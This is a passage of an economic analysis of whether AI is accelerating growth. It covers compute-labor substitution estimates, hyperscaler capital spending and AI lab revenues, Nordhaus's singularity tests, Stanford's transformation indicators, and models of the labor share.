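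In the second model, researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, so the relevant input is the number of such experiments rather than raw compute. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

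One company's history can support both answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and the company hires ten times as many researchers and uses a thousand times as much research compute. Compute per researcher has risen a hundredfold while its relative price has fallen tenfold, so the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is 2.

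But suppose the company's largest model also takes a thousand times as much compute to train as before. An experiment of that size now costs a hundred times as much relative to wages. The company can run only as many experiments at the size of its largest model as it used to, so each researcher gets a tenth as many. The relative price has risen a hundredfold while the number of experiments per researcher has fallen only tenfold, so the elasticity is 0.5.

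The second estimate has a serious weakness because Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, so the estimate depends on how the number of employees changed. They acknowledge that it could be badly wrong. Epoch AI has since found that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. An error in the ratio would not matter if it were the same throughout, but the true ratio may well have changed over the ten years.

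Whitfill and Wu give one statistical reason to doubt the first model, though it is a weak one. Their estimate changed when they accounted for training compute, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. The test is weak because they calculated research compute from training compute.

They also repeated both estimates with different data and methods.

| Data or method | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with frontier experiments |
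|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case. This overstates the first model's agreement with the others, since its estimate of 0.89 is below one, which points to complements. The estimate from 2020 onward has a standard error of 0.67, so it is also compatible with complements.

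Which model is right depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. A company that can learn what it needs from tests at a thousandth of full scale can run a thousand of them for the price of one full-scale test. If AI systems doing research kept finding ways to learn from smaller tests, the compute bottleneck would keep easing. Data that end in 2024, before AI did much research, can't show whether this will happen. The paper makes a good case that the question matters, but it gives little reason to favor either answer.

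### Who is paying for the chips?

Capital spending by the largest cloud and internet companies (hyperscalers) rose from $154 billion in 2023 to $416 billion in 2025. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the 2026 total at $777 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta alone spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

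In June, Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at those four companies and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow was growing by about 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter, and *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that it did.

Free cash flow is the operating cash left after capital spending. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports third-quarter free cash flow of −$33.5 billion for Amazon, −$9.1 billion for Google's parent Alphabet, −$2.1 billion for Meta and +$18.6 billion for Microsoft. The four had a combined shortfall of about $26 billion, or roughly an eighth of what they spent. Some of the shortfall had little to do with data centers, since Alphabet also paid a $5.2 billion European fine.

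Cash from operations still covers most of the spending, but investors are funding more of it than before. By June 2026, the five hyperscalers had raised $255 billion that year by selling shares and bonds, more than twice their total for 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). Meta still had $82 billion in cash and securities in October, but Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, argues that the boom now depends on investors' willingness to fund it.

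A company can have negative free cash flow and still be profitable. If it pays $60 billion for servers that last six years, its cash falls by $60 billion at once, but its accountants deduct only $10 billion a year from profit. All five hyperscalers were still profitable in June.

Even when companies pay for compute with their own money, most of that money comes from advertising, online shopping and older software rather than from AI. In August, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cited an estimate of nearly $200 billion a year for the whole generative AI market, about a quarter of what the hyperscalers are spending in 2026.

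A fairer comparison spreads the cost over the life of the equipment. Over six years, all the hyperscalers' capital spending from 2024 to 2026 comes to about $240 billion a year, before electricity, staff and interest. Some of that spending isn't for AI, and buildings last much longer than six years, so AI revenue is not far from covering the cost of the chips. It could soon exceed that cost at recent growth rates. For now, though, the loop depends on money from older businesses and from investors who expect a return from AI.

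Of the two leading AI laboratories, only Anthropic appears to cover its compute spending with sales. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter. Its revenue was running at $65 billion a year by the end of July, or more than $16 billion a quarter. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its annual revenue rate was about $21 billion in January, just over $40 billion in August and, Parekh (2026) estimates in *AI*, about $70 billion in late November. Those rates suggest sales of only a little over $40 billion for the year, so OpenAI still needs outside money to pay for its chips.

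Both companies have committed to buying far more compute. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Half of that falls due by the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year. Anthropic's current revenue would not cover this, so the company is counting on further growth.

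That growth remains extraordinary, but it is no longer speeding up. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to about $55 billion in March, $105 billion in August and roughly $150 billion in November. The implied doubling time rose from about three and a half months to a little over four, and then to between six and eight. The dates are approximate, and the companies count sales through cloud platforms differently. Still, the pattern fits You and Bye's suggestion that coding agents became good enough to sell widely around the end of 2025 and caused a temporary surge.

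Reinvestment alone doesn't make growth run away. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, describe the capital K behind AI with the equation

dK/dt = rK^ζ − δK − χ

where δK is wear and tear, χ is the cost of putting AI to use, and rK^ζ is what comes back for reinvestment. Capital can reach infinity at a finite date only if ζ (zeta) exceeds one, so that doubling the capital more than doubles the return. At a ζ of 1.2, for example, the return rises 2.3-fold.

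Revenue at the two laboratories grew about fivefold in eleven months, while their compute spending grew three- to fourfold a year. One year of data isn't enough to tell whether a ζ above one caused this difference. AI software also improved over those months, so each chip would have earned more even if ζ were exactly one. A shortage would raise earnings per chip too, and Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

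### Steady compute growth, faster progress

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips. The slower pace may not last, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of Google's own AI chips through its partner Broadcom doubled in a single quarter.

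By contrast, capability growth has sped up. Time horizons have been doubling faster, and Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast on a broad index of benchmarks. In *The Epoch Brief* in November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted.

Suppose each doubling of compute adds the same number of points to a model's score. After 2023, compute growth slowed from sixfold a year (2.6 doublings) to 2.5-fold (1.3 doublings). If only compute mattered, the rate of progress should have halved, but it has increased.

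METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress from March 2024 until then. Worldwide chip sales were growing about 2.5-fold a year in both periods, so compute growth did not speed up when progress did. This is evidence against compute as the explanation. A delay between buying chips and using them doesn't explain the acceleration either. Chip sales surged in 2023, before both periods, so those chips should have raised progress mainly in the earlier, slower period.

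Hyperscalers' capital spending grew by 56% in 2024, 73% in 2025 and 87% in 2026, but growth in computing power did not speed up to match. Presumably a larger share of the money went to buildings, power equipment and higher prices.

However, worldwide sales may be a poor measure of the compute used for the best models. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, faster than the world total. Tadepalli may therefore still be right that Anthropic's acceleration came from having more compute for experiments.

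Better chips may also explain some of the acceleration. Epoch AI's basic measure counts how many simple calculations a chip can do, but running a large model also depends on how fast the chip can move data to and from memory. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold (2.2 doublings) in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold (1.4 doublings). If the gap between the two measures is new, better hardware alone could have made progress about 60% faster in the example above, but if the gap was just as large in earlier years, it explains none of the acceleration.

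Companies now use much of their compute to run models, even in research. Reasoning models write out long solutions, reinforcement learning takes many attempts at each task, and researchers hand work to coding agents. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month. If results improve because companies run models more, the gains could look like better software.

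The share of compute that goes to research may also have changed. If a company's total compute grows 2.5-fold in a year and research goes from 20% of it to 40%, research compute grows fivefold. The share could also fall, because chips serving paying customers are unavailable for experiments. Epoch AI has enough data to separate research compute from other compute at only three companies (Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai), which is too few to establish how the share has changed across the industry.

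Software efficiency here, like total factor productivity, is the progress that remains after subtracting measured inputs, in this case compute, so it includes whatever the compute figures miss. Better software is still the most plausible main cause of the acceleration, because growth in raw computing power has not sped up, and the other explanations require several changes to have happened at about the right time. Software progress is certainly large. According to Epoch AI, the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper chips would be hard-pressed to explain the upper end. But this doesn't show that software progress is accelerating, and people rather than AI may have made most of the gains.

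### What a sharp fall in spending would reveal

If companies stopped buying chips, the total stock would stop growing long before it shrank much, because servers last for years (Google expects six from its own). Laboratories would then have better AI researchers every few months but roughly the same compute, which is close to the situation that Whitfill and Wu analyze. If labor can replace compute and λ/β exceeds one, software efficiency should rise faster and faster. If labor and compute are complements, progress should slow even as the AI researchers improve.

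If compute spending fell, the reason would matter. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so the cut isn't evidence about demand or AI research. A laboratory short of money might take chips away from customers to protect its research, or give customers more chips to raise cash. The useful measures would be research compute at the leading laboratories and how much capability they got from each unit of it.

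If companies stopped expanding their research compute, the effect on AI progress would take time to appear. Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, so equipment would keep arriving after such a decision. Researchers would also have a backlog of ideas to work through. Rapid progress in the first six months would therefore be weak evidence of an intelligence explosion, but two years of accelerating progress on a flat supply of research compute would be strong evidence.

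Slower progress would be harder to interpret, because both capital feedback and an ordinary boom predict it. Chip rents would again help to tell them apart. If a boom had overbuilt, rents would fall below the cost of replacing the chips, and spending would stay low. Under capital feedback, rents would stay above that cost, and companies could start buying chips again out of their own revenue.

Spending may level off instead of crashing, which would provide a milder version of this test. Analysts expect hyperscalers' capital spending to reach about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay near that level until 2030, according to Vanguard's chart. Compute would then grow more slowly, and most of its growth would come from better and cheaper chips. If AI progress were still speeding up in 2029, rising spending could not be the reason.

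Analysts have badly underestimated AI capital spending before. Their forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026). But spending cannot keep growing by 70% a year for long, because at that rate it would rise from its 2026 level to equal today's entire world output in about ten years.

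## Has economic growth begun to accelerate?

Economic growth has not begun to accelerate. World output is growing by about 3% a year, down from an average of 3.7% between 2000 and 2019, and American productivity is growing at about its usual pace. This is stronger evidence against an account of runaway growth the earlier growth should rise under that account.

### Three paths from 3% growth

The table shows growth rates on three illustrative paths, all starting from today's 3%.

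| Years from now | Capital gradually replaces labor | Hyperbola | AI suddenly becomes able to do most work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 3.6% | 3% |
| 20 | 4.6% | 4.5% | 3% |
| 30 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 40% |
| 40 | 7.8% | 8.8% | 40% |
| 50 | 10% | 17% | 40% |
| 60 | 14% | 300% | 40% |

The capital path uses a model by the economist William Nordhaus, explained below, with starting values chosen to give 3% growth. The hyperbola uses Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for b. The last path, an intelligence explosion, arbitrarily assumes that AI becomes able to do most work after 25 years. Its jump to 40% growth is based on a 2001 model by Hanson, which Erdil and Besiroglu summarize. In Hanson's model, AI is at first so expensive that it does only the jobs where its advantage over people is greatest, and growth is an ordinary 4.3% a year. Once AI does most jobs, output grows about as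 fast as computing improves.

The capital path and the hyperbola are almost identical for 30 years, so we could not tell them apart from output growth alone before the 2050s. Even the rise in growth would be hard to see at first. If annual growth typically differs from its average by one percentage point, the difference between two ten-year averages has a standard error of about 0.45 points, so a rise of 0.6 or 0.7 points over a decade could easily be chance.

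On the third path, there is no warning in output data, partly because the AI industry is still small. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is just over 0.1% of world output, so even its fivefold growth in 2026 added at most about 0.1 percentage points to world growth.

The other reason is that the need for human work limits production until machines can do nearly everything. Suppose making a product takes 100 tasks, each requiring the same amount of human work. AI takes over one task a year at negligible cost, and the workers move to the remaining tasks. The first year's automation raises output by 1%. When 50 tasks remain, automating another adds 2%. When ten remain, it adds 11%, and when two remain, it doubles output. Growth speeds up even though the pace of automation is constant, but halfway through it is only one percentage point higher than at the start.

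If AI took over ten of the 100 tasks in a single year, however, output would rise by 11% straight away. Growth of 3% is therefore good evidence that AI has not recently replaced a tenth of human work in one year, but much weaker evidence about what AI will do next.

### Runaway growth from steady progress

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, shows that economic growth can keep accelerating even if technology improves at a constant pace. He defines a singularity as a growth rate that keeps rising after computing and AI cross some boundary, and uses growth of 20% a year as the practical threshold.

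In his model, output comes from information capital, such as computers and software, and from everything else, which he lumps together as labor. The growth rate of output is

g = θ(h + k) + (1 − θ)n

where θ (theta) is capital's share of income, h is how fast each unit of capital becomes more productive, k is how fast the stock of capital grows, and n is how fast labor grows. If capital receives 23% of income, its productivity rises by 10% a year, its stock grows by 3% and labor is constant, output grows by 0.23 × 13%, or 3%.

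How capital's share of income changes depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. The ratio of capital's income to labor's income grows by (σ − 1)/σ times the growth of effective capital (h + k) relative to labor. With σ at 1.25 that factor is 0.2, so growth of 13% in effective capital raises the ratio by 2.6% a year. Capital's share rises from 23% to 28% in ten years and to 66% in sixty. A larger share makes output grow faster, the extra output pays for more capital, and the share then rises faster.

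With σ at 0.8, the factor is −0.25, so capital's share shrinks toward zero and output per person eventually stops growing, however fast computers improve. If σ is exactly one, capital's share stays the same and growth settles at a constant rate.

Nordhaus ran a simulation with constant labor, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital productivity rising by 10% a year. Growth passed 200%, the top of the chart's scale, after about 70 years. The table's version is slower because it has different starting values. Wages were also growing by 200% a year in year 80, although workers' share of income had fallen almost to zero.

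He also considers whether consumers could accelerate growth by spending a growing share of their income on goods that technology makes cheaper. In data on 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012, the categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed the growth of total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even if spending had shifted toward those categories, growth could only approach the pace of the fastest-improving industry.

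### Six tests on American data

Nordhaus turned the model into six tests.

| Test | What he found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Is the elasticity between capital and labor above one? | Close to one, and too uncertain to place on either side | Ambiguous |
| Is productivity growth rising? | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | By about 0.2 points a year since 1990 and nearly 0.5 since 2000 | Positive, but about 100 years away |
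| Is capital growing ever faster relative to output? | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Is information capital a growing part of all capital? | Yes, especially intellectual property, though the share of computers and related equipment has recently fallen | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
| Is unmeasured progress in computing raising productivity in other industries? | Not across a broad range of industries, through 2014 | Negative |

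The estimate of about a century comes from extending trends in a straight line. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income passes 80%. If the American share rose by 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years.

A straight-line projection suits this model poorly, because capital's share rises slowly at first and then faster. On the capital path in the first table, it gains about five points in the first decade and nine in the sixth. If Nordhaus's model is right, his projected date is probably too late. But the share may be rising for reasons unrelated to computers, such as housing or measurement errors, in which case the projection is not evidence about a singularity.

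The elasticity test measures how easily today's machines replace workers, but the dispute is about machines that don't exist yet. Growth may also accelerate without an elasticity above one. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy that accumulates both capital and data. Data has diminishing returns, and accumulating only one of the two gives finite growth. But each feeds the other, so together they make output infinite at a finite date. The model doesn't need Nordhaus's assumptions that technology improves at a constant exponential rate and that capital and labor are gross substitutes.

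The tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) changed between drafts. A forum discussion of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, lists tests of whether capital is getting cheap and whether wage growth is accelerating, which seem to come from the first draft, of 2015. The 2017 revision and the published version have the elasticity and mismeasurement tests instead. The published introduction, reprinted in *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), describes the conclusion as tentative and adds that the tests can give early warning.

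Nordhaus's evidence is older than its 2021 publication date suggests. In *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the productivity files date from 2019 and the file on capital stocks dates from June 2014. The tests on capital stocks therefore seem to describe an economy from before the current wave of AI.

In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson responded to the first draft by pointing out that four of the six predictions had the wrong sign and that the best estimates also put the elasticity below one. He still thought the paper set a good standard, and asked whether anyone could find a simple, concrete model of a singularity that fitted the data better. *Data-Driven Automation* offers another model, but its proof that output could become infinite does not show that it fits the data.

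A participant in the forum discussion objected that Nordhaus relies on a fairly small amount of short-term data and on strong assumptions about technological change. The objection is fair, but Roodman, who uses a much longer history, has an equation that does not represent machines replacing workers at all. Nordhaus's negative results are good evidence that no acceleration was under way in the 2010s, but the figure of 100 years deserves much less confidence.

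### Stanford's twelve indicators

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab built its Transformation Tracker as a successor to these tests. The tracker keeps Nordhaus's tests of productivity growth, capital's share and information capital, and uses several data series for some of them. It drops the elasticity test because estimates are hard to keep current and consistent, and the unmeasured productivity test because no regular data exist.

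The Lab grades each of its 12 indicators against its own history. It fits a straight trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and allows for the tendency of one unusual year to follow another. It then simulates many continuations in which the trend goes flat after 2010, and compares the latest one-year average with the simulated range. A reading at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one from the 80th up to the 95th counts as mild evidence. A reading at or below the 20th counts as contradictory, and the rest are neutral.

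These were the grades on July 1, 2026.

| Grade | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, TFP and labor productivity; network-adjusted capital share in electronics; the highest such share in any sector; energy consumption |
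| Contradictory | None |

In May, the tally in the Lab's research note was two strong, three mild and seven neutral. Real interest rates were neutral in an earlier version of the tracker, so the change in the tally comes from them.

If nothing had changed since 2010, about one in five of the twelve indicators, or two or three, would reach at least the mild grade by chance. Six did, which is clearly more. But several of the indicators overlap, so one wave of spending on software and data centers could raise them together.

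The strong grades don't necessarily indicate acceleration, because the Lab deliberately counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. For example, a share that had risen by 0.3 points a year since 1997 would be nearly five points above its 2010 level by 2026, which could be enough for a strong grade. The Lab notes that both indicators with strong grades are continuing their historical upward trends. Counting such trends is reasonable for measuring how far an economy has moved toward relying on capital, but a trend that began before modern AI can't show that AI has started a feedback loop.

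The three indicators that measure growth directly are all neutral. If an acceleration had already spread through the American economy, it should have appeared in them first.

### Should capital rise or fall relative to output?

The capital-output ratio is the value of an economy's machines, buildings and software divided by the value of what it produces in a year. Nordhaus expects the ratio to rise faster and faster as a singularity approaches. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab expects it to fall eventually, and leaves it out of the tracker because the direction of change is unclear.

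The Lab's reasoning follows from the formula for self-replicating capital, Y = AK, in which the ratio of capital to output is 1/A. If each machine can produce half its own value in a year, capital is worth two years of output. If engineers double A, capital is worth only one year of output. An economy whose machines keep getting better at making machines therefore needs less and less capital for each unit of output.

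Nordhaus reaches the opposite answer mainly because he counts capital differently. Suppose a firm replaces a $1,000 computer with one that costs the same but is twice as fast. Nordhaus adjusts for quality, which doubles the firm's capital in this example, whereas counting by cost leaves it unchanged. The same model supports both predictions because, on the capital path in the first table, capital counted by cost falls by about half relative to output over 60 years, while quality-adjusted capital rises nearly 200-fold.

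Nordhaus found that the ratio fell slowly, which is still evidence against his model because he used official figures that adjust for quality. But a falling ratio is not evidence against runaway growth in general.

Timing also makes the ratio harder to interpret. The Lab notes that some kinds of capital may multiply before automation is broad enough to raise output much, which would push the ratio up. The ratio would also rise if companies built data centers that nobody turned out to need. More useful evidence would come later, if the ratio measured by cost fell for years despite heavy investment while output growth sped up. Overbuilding could not produce this pattern, because the extra capital would add too little output.

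### Productivity and AI investment

US productivity growth seemed as if it might be accelerating in 2025. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* reports that productivity grew at an annualized rate of 4.9% that quarter, compared with the 3% economists had expected, and links this to heavy investment in AI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics later revised the figure up to 5.2%.

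Productivity growth was much weaker in the next quarter. The bureau first estimated it at 2.8%, according to *Productivity Jumped in Q4*, a reprint of the official release in the trade paper Used Car News. A later release, reprinted there as *Productivity Increased in Q4*, cut the estimate by more than a third, to 1.8%, and put average productivity growth for 2025 at 2.1%.

The bureau puts productivity growth over the whole business cycle at 2.2% a year, close to the roughly 2% that has long been normal in rich countries. The Stanford tracker's July readings also show no break in labor productivity or TFP. The single quarter of 5.2% growth is therefore best explained as noise.

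AI has a more visible effect on American output through spending. The hyperscalers' capital spending is due to rise by about $360 billion in 2026, a little over 1% of US output. If all the extra money bought American goods and services at unchanged prices, it would add just over one percentage point to growth. The contribution must be smaller than that, because imported chips don't count as American output, some of the data centers are abroad, and part of the increase reflects higher prices.

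This contribution is weak evidence about whether AI can replace labor, because building a data center raises output in the year of construction even if its chips later earn nothing. The contribution also depends on spending continuing to rise. If spending levels off after 2027, as analysts forecast, the investment will still be enormous but will add almost nothing to growth. Growth would then have to come from how people and firms use the chips.

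### Could faster growth be hidden or delayed?

Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued in 2015 that Silicon Valley was causing an explosion of productivity that was not captured in official statistics. Nordhaus accepts that the statistics understate progress in some products, such as cell phones. But if a company's software improves more than the statistics show, and the company uses it to make more furniture, the extra furniture still appears in measured output. Hidden progress in computing should therefore appear as faster productivity growth in industries that use computers, and through 2014 it did not. This argument works less well for products that people use directly, such as a free chatbot that helps someone plan a holiday.

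Measurement error could easily hide the start of an acceleration, though not growth of 20% a year. Epoch AI estimates that official statistics have understated US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because of Nvidia. That is about half the rise that the capital path or the hyperbola implies over a decade. If statisticians corrected the error only from some date onward, measured growth would jump even if the economy had not changed. A jump of less than a percentage point in official growth is therefore weak evidence of an acceleration until someone has checked whether the accounting changed too.

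Delays in adoption more plausibly explain why productivity lags behind AI. Surveys collected by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab show that individual use of AI has generally risen, though some recent data show workplace use falling. Companies in four rich countries expect to increase their use of every kind of AI they were asked about, except text generation, within three years. They expect especially large increases for robots and autonomous vehicles, which the physical side of capital feedback would need.

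Slow adoption of AI can explain slow growth for a while, but anyone who relies on this explanation should say how long the delay will last, since otherwise no amount of slow growth would count against the theory. The surveys suggest about three years. If companies have expanded their use of AI as planned by 2029 and productivity is still growing by 2% a year, slow adoption will be a weak explanation.

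### Is explosive growth likely?

Erdil and Besiroglu review three arguments for explosive growth and nine against. Their argument from increasing returns is close to Davidson's, in which AI workers produce ideas as well as goods. Another is that growth could be explosive even without new ideas if AI workers are cheap enough to multiply quickly.

They assume that labor receives 70% of income and that an AI system does the work of one average American worker. Output then grows by more than 30% a year if building such a system costs less than

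$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people invest. At an investment rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000. They arrive at almost exactly that cost by dividing a best guess of the brain's computing speed, 10^15 operations a second, by what chips could do per dollar in 2023.

This calculation is very sensitive to the estimate of the brain's computing capacity. Nordhaus puts it at about 10^18 operations a second, which would make each AI worker cost $15 million. Computing costs would then have to halve ten times before the condition held. Even if computing cost only $15,000 per AI worker, people would have to invest about 43% of output if each worker also needed one of Binder's $30,000 robots. The argument shows that explosive growth doesn't depend on a stream of brilliant discoveries, but it can't show that AI workers are already cheap enough.

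Several arguments against expecting growth to accelerate concern bottlenecks. In a 2018 model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, growth can stay limited even when automation is nearly complete, because the few remaining tasks are essential and hard to improve. Customers might also insist on human teachers or nurses. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that critics rarely calculate how much growth such limits would still allow.

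In the example of 100 tasks, if people must always do five of them, automating the other 95 raises output 20-fold, after which human labor limits it again. Reaching that level in ten years would mean average growth of about 35% a year, which is explosive growth by Erdil and Besiroglu's definition. Over 30 years, it would mean about 10% a year. So a bottleneck may limit how far output can rise and still allow a decade of explosive growth. The strongest argument against explosive growth is therefore that automation will be slow, rather than that some tasks will always need people.

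Regulation could slow growth. Erdil and Besiroglu think that holding growth down would generally take lasting coordination between countries, because each country would gain from using AI while the others held back. But uncoordinated rules could still delay automation, and thirty years of local licensing disputes and building permits might be enough to cut growth from 35% to 10%.

They estimate about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, but warn against high confidence because they apply their models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. Davidson's estimate was 30%, assuming sufficiently advanced AI. AI has advanced a great deal since both estimates, which makes widespread automation more likely. But it is still largely unclear how quickly firms will adopt AI and how hard the last tasks will be to automate, and explosive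 growth depends on both.

### Results that separate the accounts

Growth in output, labor productivity and energy use would eventually rise under all three accounts, so these indicators only test for explosive growth in general. Capital's share of income would also rise once machines could do most work, whichever feedback loop made that possible. Trammell and Korinek note that AI can even lower the growth rate in standard models, so a slowdown would not prove that AI had little effect on the economy.

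TFP is more informative when compared with output. With capital feedback and unchanged technology, output growth would speed up because there was more capital, while TFP growth would stay low. In the other two accounts, TFP growth should rise. Hyperbolic growth would raise it across many industries, while an intelligence explosion would at first raise it mainly in software. The acceleration in American software after 2017 fits the second of these patterns, but it came too early for AI research to have caused it.

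The accounts predict different mixes of capital, a difference that Nordhaus's tests overlook. He expects information capital to approach 100% of all capital near a singularity, whereas Binder's self-copying factories would need far more machinery and construction than data centers. If physical capital were reproducing itself, the share of information equipment might fall even as growth rose sharply. In the Stanford tracker, that share has recovered to about its level in the early 2000s. Heavy spending on computers would produce this recovery with or without an intelligence explosion, and the recovery is not evidence that factories have begun to copy themselves.

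## What would a falling labor share show?

Capital feedback should eventually shrink workers' share of what the economy produces. American workers' share is now the lowest on record, but it has fallen slowly, and the fall began around 2001, long before AI could do much paid work. A decline would be evidence for capital feedback over other explanations only if it were several times faster and reached the industries that make machines.

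### Why accumulation lowers the labor share

Take the extreme case in which machines can do everything that workers do. Trammell and Korinek write the economy's output as

Y = AK + BL

where A is what each of K machines produces in a year, and B is what each of L workers produces. The labor share is therefore BL/(AK + BL). Machines can multiply and the number of workers is fixed, so AK grows until BL is a negligible part of the total.

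For example, 50 machines and 100 workers might each produce one unit a year, with a new machine costing one unit. Output is 150 and workers receive 100, so the labor share is 67%. As in the earlier examples, people invest 30% of output and 5% of machines wear out each year. After about five years there are 500 machines, output is 600, and the labor share is 17%. After a little under 14 years there are 5,000 machines, output is 5,100, and the labor share is 2%, although workers still receive 100 units a year.

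If machines are good but imperfect substitutes for workers, labor's share falls more slowly. The table starts from the same 67% and holds technology and the number of workers fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labor share after capital grows tenfold | Labor share after capital grows a hundredfold | Wages after capital grows a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 17% | 2% | unchanged |
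| 2 | 39% | 17% | 4 times as high |
| 1.25 | 56% | 44% | 5.1 times as high |
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 4.6 times as high |
| 0.5 | 95% | 99.5% | 2.2 times as high |

Wages rise in every row but the first, because workers with more machines produce more. With an elasticity of 2, output grows 16-fold, so workers can lose three quarters of their share and still earn four times as much.

Wages can also fall. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, robots work alone, while other machines serve as equipment for people. When the robots improve, owners move capital from equipment to robots, which makes workers less productive. If equipment earns a third of income where people work, technology there has to improve more than half as fast as the robots do, or wages decline. The labor share alone therefore can't show whether workers are getting poorer.

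### Faster growth with a steady share

If AI automates research but production still needs workers, growth can speed up while the labor share stays the same. Each discovery makes workers more productive, and their pay rises along with output. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. The surge in research could last for years, even if ideas got harder to find fast enough to end it eventually. A steady labor share is therefore weak evidence against an intelligence explosion.

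The labor share can also stay constant while machines build more machines without workers. In the variant where robots build robots but consumer goods need both machines and workers, Trammell and Korinek find a constant labor share if the elasticity of substitution between them in the consumer sector is exactly one. The share is constant across the whole economy because machines get cheaper as their number grows. If the stock of machines grows by 25% a year and consumption by 8%, the price of machines relative to consumer goods falls by about 17% a year, and the value of new machines remains a fixed part of national income. If three tenths of the machines build other machines, and machines earn a third of income in the consumer sector, workers would receive 58% of national income every year. The loop would be visible only in figures for the machine-making industries, such as the network-adjusted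 capital share.

Tasks that are hard to automate can protect workers' share of income for a long time. In the bottleneck model by Aghion and colleagues, which Trammell and Korinek review, doing more of one task is a poor replacement for doing another. Suppose machines do 90 of 100 tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If machines do 18 times as much of each automated task as workers do of each remaining one, each automated task receives one eighteenth as much spending as each human task. For every 10 units spent on the ten human tasks, 5 are spent on the 90 automated ones, so workers still earn 67% of income.

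If machines suddenly took over five of those ten tasks, the labor share would drop to about 31%. It would return to 67% once the number of machines had grown about four and a half times, because the five tasks still done by people would then be much scarcer than the rest. A burst of automation in an ordinary boom could therefore cause a large fall that later reverses. People also invent new tasks, which has partly offset past automation. Neither effect would protect the labor share if machines became able to do everything people can do, including the new tasks.

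### How low is the American labor share?

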